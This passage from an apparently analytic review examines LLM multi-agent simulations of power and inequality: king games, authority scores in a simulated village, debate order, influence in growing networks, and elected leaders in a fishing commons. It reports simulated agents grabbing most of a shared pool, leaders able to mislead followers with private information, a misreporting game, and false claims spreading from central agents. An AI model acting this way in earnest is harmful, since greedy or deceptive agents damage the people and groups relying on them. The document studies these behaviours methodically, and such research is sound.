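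The king's restraint therefore depended on the length of the game. A longer game would probably raise the equality score without making the king less willing to take almost everything at the end. Scoring each round separately would show this change in the king's behavior.

Citizens also took more in the last round. With Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, the total payoff in the symmetric game was exactly 920, which fits four citizens taking $15 each for eleven rounds and $30 each in the last. Each citizen's payoff fell from 20 to 10 in the last round, so payoff equality was still 1.000.

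The last round is also the best match for the one-round human experiment, in which the kings took about $48. GPT-4o's king took far less than that in the first round, an average of $17.40, but more in the last. Borah instead compares the first round and, using an incorrect human figure of $18.16, concludes that GPT-4o's king was the closest to the human kings.

### Did the king cause the collapses?

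Borah measured the share of the remaining pool that the boss or king took each round and averaged it over the run. Pools collapsed sooner when this average was higher. Its correlation with the number of rounds the pool lasted was −0.86 across the eleven models and −0.93 in the six-model analysis.

Some of this correlation is built into the measure. Grok-4.1's king took nothing in the first round and 95 per cent of the remaining pool in the second, an average of 47.5 per cent. If it had taken nothing until round 12 and then 95 per cent, the average would have been 7.9 per cent. Taking a smaller share can make a run last longer, but a long run can also lower the average by adding rounds in which the king takes little.

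Comparing bosses with kings gives better evidence, because the games differ mainly in the $30 limit on what a boss can take. Across six models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. Of the 30 pairs of runs with matching seeds, the boss's pool lasted longer in 22 and the king's in one. Some of the harm may come from the peasants' fear rather than the king's greed, but removing the limit led to earlier collapse either way.

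The word "king" could also have encouraged agents to act like greedy rulers in stories. Borah tested this by renaming the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A". GPT-4o's king took 30.0 per cent of the remaining pool under the neutral name and 29.7 per cent under the original one, and all five pools still lasted 12 rounds. GPT-4o-mini's king took 98.3 per cent and 96.1 per cent respectively, and all five pools still collapsed. The labels seem to matter little for these two models, although the test did not cover the other nine or the misreporting game.

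### What the design leaves out

Each society has only four agents, all running on the same model, so GPT-4o's good results could come from its king's restraint, its peasants' restraint or both. Testing a GPT-4o-mini king with GPT-4o peasants, and the reverse, would help show which. Stronger models are also available now, and they might plan further ahead or lie more effectively.

Five runs can provide very little evidence. Borah set the models to choose their most likely output each time, and for some models all five runs gave identical results. Grok-4.1's score of 0.962 has a published confidence interval of ±0.000 only because its five runs were identical. When Borah made GPT-4o's choices more random, its pool survived in four of five runs of the king game instead of all five.

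The rules also fix who has power. Peasants cannot talk to one another, punish the king, limit what it takes or replace it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which five agents write their own rules and can fine members who catch too much, transfer resources or remove someone from the group. When fish were abundant, the share of runs in which all five agents survived was 22.5 percentage points higher with self-government. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to feed everyone. Agents then proposed laws that would have saved the group by removing some members, but voted those laws down. Measuring power in such a society requires tracking both who can get a rule passed and how much each agent can take.

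## Equal endowments with unequal influence over decisions

In SovSim, the rules make one agent king. In societies where no agent has that authority, some may still come to steer the others because they make more proposals, speak earlier or attract more attention. This influence is harder to measure than a king's because researchers have to infer it from the agents' behavior instead of reading it from the rules.

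### Proposals in a simulated village

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* describes CAREB-MAS, a simulated village with no prices, votes or chief. Its 18 agents run on DeepSeek-V3. Two families have six members each, and the other six agents have no relatives. In one condition, all the agents start out equally skilled at making three goods. Each run lasts 30 rounds, and the researchers used five seeds per condition. A round has four steps:

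1. The software sorts the agents into communities, mainly by how much they trust one another.
2. In two rounds of discussion, the agents give short speeches and propose how to divide working time among the goods. Each agent proposes a plan for itself and can propose plans for up to three others.
3. Each agent chooses its own division of work. No proposal is binding.
4. Each community pools its output, and the software shares out each good in proportion to the members' preferences for it.

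An agent has high "decision authority" if the others' final choices closely match what it proposed for them. In a regression that controlled for the other variables, agents that made one standard deviation more proposals had 0.820 standard deviations more authority. The coefficient for accumulated utility, a measure of how well an agent's consumption has met its preferences, was only 0.096 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that authority comes from control of the agenda rather than from accumulated utility.

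### Why authority could not pay

The sharing rule prevents an agent with authority from doing better than its neighbours. Suppose a community makes 12 units of a good and its members' preference weights for that good add up to 4. Each member then receives 3 units per point of preference. An agent's utility in a round is the lowest of these ratios across the three goods, because the agent needs them in fixed proportions. Every member has the same ratios, so every member gets the same utility from that round's output, no matter who worked hardest or whose plan the community followed.

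Leftover goods are also divided in proportion to preferences, so two agents that start with no goods and are always in the same community will have identical utility after 30 rounds. An agent that persuades others to make more of a scarce good helps its neighbours exactly as much as itself. The coefficient of 0.096 is therefore not evidence that authority is generally worthless to its holder. A better test would let agents keep what they make in half of the runs and compare those runs with the rest.

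When agents had equal skills, average accumulated utility differed between communities. It was 51.0 in the first family, 42.4 in the second and 42.9 among the agents without relatives. If every agent had its group's average, the Gini coefficient would be 0.04. Differences within groups can only raise it, so the true coefficient is at least 0.04. The study plots the differences within groups but gives no index of them.

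The 20 per cent gap between the families is odd, because they have the same size and skills. Random differences in the agents' preferences could have caused it. So could the order of turns, if the first family always goes first, since each agent sees the proposals already made in that round. The researchers attribute the second family's low utility to "structural disadvantage", but the equal-skill condition has no structural difference between the families.

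### What the authority score counts

For an agent that makes k proposals to others, the published formula is

authority = 1 ÷ (w × Σ‖proposal − final choice‖²), with w = 1 + 1/k,

where the sum covers all k proposals. An agent that makes none scores 0. The formula cannot be quite right as printed, because a perfect match would mean dividing by zero, whereas the researchers describe a score that approaches 1. Adding 1 to the denominator would fix this.

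The weight w makes the denominator equal to k + 1 times the average squared distance. At the same average squared distance, the denominator is twice as large for an agent with three proposals as for an agent with one, so the more active agent has the lower score. The strong positive link between proposals and authority must therefore have another explanation. Either frequent proposers match the others' choices much more closely, or the link mostly reflects the gap between agents that make proposals and agents that score 0 because they make none.

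That gap could produce the whole result. If half of the agents made no proposals, the rest made one, two or three equally often, and every proposer had the same authority score however many they made, the correlation between proposals and authority would be 0.87. The published coefficient is from a regression with several variables, but the others matter little, since adding the number of proposals raised the share of variation explained from 11 to 70 per cent. Repeating the regression without the agents that made no proposals would show how much of the link remains.

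A close match also doesn't prove influence. The agents soon settled into specialised work and then hardly changed it, so an agent could score well by proposing that its neighbours do what they did last time. Such an agent would resemble Dahl's man on the street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right when they already do. To detect influence, researchers could rerun a round with some proposals withheld. The study did not do this, and it cautions that its regressions do not identify a causal mechanism.

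The regression's 540 observations are another weakness. Eighteen agents over 30 rounds give 540 observations per run, so five runs should have given 2,700. The researchers may have averaged the runs or analysed only one. Either way, observations of the same agent in successive rounds are not independent.

The researchers removed the agents' modules for emotion, moral judgement and social identity. Average authority among DeepSeek agents then fell by 70 per cent, from 0.186 to 0.056. But the share of proposals addressed to others also fell, from 44 to 14 per cent, so the drop in authority may only reflect more zero scores. With Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, authority fell by 39 per cent while the number of proposals fell by only 13 per cent, so zero scores probably explain less of the drop. The GPT-4o-mini results match DeepSeek's to three decimal places on several measures, which is very unlikely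 for two different models, so they are not independent confirmation.

When skills were equal, agents that changed their work to suit their community gained no detectable authority, which fits the idea that steering and accommodating are different roles. The paper calls this the Atlas paradox, after the Titan who holds up the sky without ruling it. The scoring contributes to this result, because an agent that follows another agent's plan raises that other agent's authority.

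### Speaking first with equal votes

A cleaner test of agenda control changes only the order in which agents speak. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) did this with teams of three agents answering multiple-choice questions. Two agents ran on the same weaker model and one on a stronger model. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the team's answer. Each agent had one vote, and there were no resources.

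The researchers first asked each model the questions on its own. They then looked at debates in which the two models had started with different answers and the team adopted one of them, which happened for about 45 per cent of questions. They measured the stronger model's influence as the share of these debates in which the team adopted its original answer. Across ten pairs of models and four sets of questions, the stronger model had substantially less influence when it spoke last than when it spoke first, and the teams also answered fewer questions correctly.

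Only the first speaker gives its opening answer before reading any others. The last speaker has already read two, and may abandon its own answer before the others see it. But in the earlier colour game, moving last was an advantage because the last player could exploit what it saw. The value of a position in the order therefore depends on whether agents are trying to outguess one another or to agree.

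Xu and colleagues kept the models, questions and rules the same, so the difference in influence must come from the speaking order and the conversation that followed from it. Instructions about how agreeable to be can also shift influence between agents with equal votes. Telling the stronger agent to be less agreeable restored some of its influence when it spoke last, and made the team more accurate.

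### Central positions in a growing network

In larger societies, agents cannot read everything, so influence also depends on whose messages reach the others. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) studies networks of agents that grew over 100 steps while the agents answered questions or debated. Preferential attachment means that agents with many connections are more likely to gain new ones. The paper uses "glass-ceiling effect" for cases where equally able or weaker agents become more central than the rest.

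Each network starts with four unconnected agents, two of each type. The two types differ in their language model, their assigned role or both. At each step, the software picks pairs of agents, often including a newcomer. In each pair, the sender writes a message to persuade the recipient to connect. The recipient decides how much communication to allow, measured in tokens (pieces of text), extra rounds of conversation and reasoning effort.

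Part of the preferential attachment is built into this procedure. If one type has sent 70 per cent of all communication so far, the software picks a sender of that type about 70 per cent of the time, even if only half the agents belong to it. The software also rescales the recipients' decisions so that every step adds the same total amount of communication. If all the senders picked in a step belong to one type, that type gets credit for the full amount, even if the recipients found every message nearly useless.

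Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that this exposure rule and the agents' choices jointly produce the hierarchy. The agents' choices can still determine which type benefits. Rerunning the networks with every agent equally likely to be picked could measure the rule's own contribution. Hashemi and colleagues made a similar comparison for songs by hiding earlier recommendations from some agents. Seeing the recommendation counts made popularity more unequal for 12 of 13 models, all except GPT-5 nano.

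The network study measures influence by dividing the communication a type sends by the communication it receives. Since recipients decide how much communication they receive, this compares the attention a type gets from others with the attention it gives them. The ratio can rank obscure agents above prominent ones. An agent that sends 2 units and receives 1 scores 2, while one that sends 30 and receives 20 scores 1.5, although it reaches far more of the network.

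When the types differed only in their models, the stronger model generally had more influence, as with GPT-4.1 against GPT-4.1-mini and similar pairs of Gemini and Llama models. Roles also affected influence, and could outweigh model strength. Among agents that all ran on Gemini-3.5-Flash, "Explainers" generally had more influence than "Verifiers", and "Proponents" more than "Opponents". The gap persisted when the Explainers and Proponents ran on the weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and the Verifiers and Opponents ran on Gemini-3.5-Flash.

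The experimenters assigned the roles, so this is good evidence that roles affect an agent's position. It is less clear that the Verifiers faced a barrier, because agents assigned to explain have more to send than agents assigned to check, who have more reason to read. Some of the "glass ceiling" may therefore be an ordinary division of labour.

### How errors from central agents spread

To test whether an agent's central position affects what other agents believe, Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze the finished networks and ran five more rounds of communication on each of 50 questions. They tracked how many agents gave correct answers and how many repeated false claims. False claims from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network than those from peripheral agents, which often did not spread beyond those agents. Correct evidence also spread better from central agents.

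Over the five rounds, correct answers became more common in networks where the central agents were reliable, and false claims became more common where they were unreliable. All the agents in this test ran on the same model, so differences in model ability cannot explain the contrast.

The researchers then reduced how much one type could send to the other, for example from Explainers to Verifiers. The share of correct answers rose modestly when the dominant type was less reliable and fell when it was more reliable. Unlike the centrality scores, this result comes from an intervention.

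Nobody measured holdings in these networks. The agents' tasks gave the two types similar chances of being right at the start, but that is equality of information, not of resources. One could calculate a Gini coefficient for the tokens and reasoning effort, which look like a resource, but it would not be separate from the measure of influence, because the study defines influence by those same amounts.

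### Elected leaders without the power to command

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) measured both resources and influence in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. They added leaders to GovSim's fishing lake scenario. In most runs, eight agents fished for up to six cycles. After each harvest, the remaining fish multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3 instead of always doubling.

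In the version with elections, four of the eight agents are candidates. Each candidate writes a fishing policy, the other four agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes leads for that cycle. The leader sees everyone's true catch, writes a report on it and opens the discussion. It cannot punish anyone or limit their catch, and every agent still decides privately how much to take. The leader's advantages are that it controls the agenda and has better information, which it can use to mislead the others.

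The table gives results for groups told to be honest. Equality uses the same scale as payoff equality, where 1 means equal catches, although the paper's text calls this measure a "Gini Index".

| Model | Leadership | Total catch (tons) | Cycles survived | Equality of catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | Fixed | 167 | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
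| GPT-4.1 | None | 153 | 3.5 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | Fixed | 151 | 3.9 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | Elected | 178 | 5.4 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 114 | 5.9 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fixed | 190 | 4.6 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Elected | 213 | 5.7 | 0.86 |

Groups with elected leaders caught the most fish with all three models, but for different reasons. Without a leader, GPT-4o groups quickly depleted the lake's fish, while Gemini groups preserved them but caught very few.

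Faulkner and colleagues report that elections increased total catch by 55.4 per cent and survival time by 128.6 per cent compared with having no leader. The gains appear smaller in their tables, where total catch rises by 43 per cent and survival time by 58 per cent, averaged over all eight combinations of model, group size and honesty instructions.

Elections had no consistent effect on equality. Equality rose with GPT-4o and Gemini and fell with GPT-4.1, whether or not the agents were told to be honest. Average equality over all eight combinations was 0.74 with elected leaders, 0.78 with no leaders and 0.85 with fixed leaders.

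The candidates' personalities probably explain much of this. The researchers told some candidates to be altruistic and others to be competitive, while agents in leaderless groups were all neutral. In GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate averaged 11.5 tons per cycle, more than twice as much as the altruistic and prosocial ones (prosocial agents try to do well together with the group). Altruistic and prosocial candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often received none, so the agents with the largest catches seldom held office.

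### Did the leaders change what others took?

The groups with fixed leaders provide a better test, because the researchers chose the leader's personality. With GPT-4o agents told to be honest, the total catch was 221 tons under a prosocial leader and 101 under a competitive one. Part of the difference is the leader's own fishing. By an estimate from these totals, the seven followers took about 4.7 tons each per cycle under the prosocial leader and between 8 and 9 under the competitive one. Agents with no leader took about 8.

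A prosocial leader thus seems to have persuaded its followers to take much less, while a competitive leader had little effect on how much its followers took. The estimate is rough because runs under prosocial leaders lasted longer and included cycles after poor regrowth, when there were fewer fish to take. Comparing only the first cycle would avoid this problem.

Faulkner and colleagues measured influence from the agents' discussions rather than from followers' catches. They built a network with a link for each time one agent mentioned another by name or nominated it to speak next. In groups with one candidate of each type, prosocial candidates received an average of 82.6 references and competitive candidates 63.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. In groups with mostly self-interested candidates, individualistic candidates scored higher than prosocial ones on a measure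 that gives more weight to references from central agents. They conclude that losing candidates remained influential.

The references show that losing candidates received attention, but other agents may have named them to complain. An agent that takes twice its share of the fish is likely to come up in the discussion, and each rebuke would raise its score. The study varied leadership experimentally but only observed this network, so its evidence about influence within elected groups is correlational.

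Tied elections provide an unused natural experiment. With four voters, two candidates can easily tie, and the software then picks the winner at random. Comparing what the other agents catch after each candidate wins a random tie-break would separate the effect of the winner's leadership from the reasons agents voted for that candidate.

### Other studies that measure resources or power

Most studies report either an index of resources or a measure of power over other agents, but not both. Lei and Lei calculated Gini coefficients for AITRAP but did not measure how far one agent could change what another did. Venkatesh and Cui measured how unevenly work was divided within large teams, which does not show who directed it.

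Lu and colleagues found that, in every team with an orchestrator, removing it lowered the success rate by 16 to 34 percentage points, averaged over combinations of the other agents. This is strong evidence that the position matters, but the agents held no resources whose distribution could be compared with the orchestrator's influence.

Small experiments on attention have the same gap, and their design can create the hierarchy they report. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes sessions of about an hour with 9 to 25 agents, some of which attracted more attention than others. The agents could see a ranking and follow one another, and the paper acknowledges that these features may have produced the leaders. The sessions were also too short to show whether the same agents would keep attracting the most attention. All the agents ran on one model, so two of them could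 agree without either influencing the other.

In some simulations, agents with more resources do have more influence. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), agents whose profiles gave them more education and income persuaded others more often. This correlation may arise simply because the language model writes more persuasive arguments for agents described as educated, or has other agents give in more readily to those described as rich.

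*From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) links influence to resources in its equations. Its agents follow formulas instead of using language models, and those ranked higher in ability have more influence over how the group divides its resources. The simulation then recalculates the ranks, so an early advantage can grow. CAREB-MAS has no such link, because its sharing rule gives everyone in a community the same utility whoever's plan they follow. Whether a Gini coefficient reflects differences in influence can therefore depend on the allocation rule.
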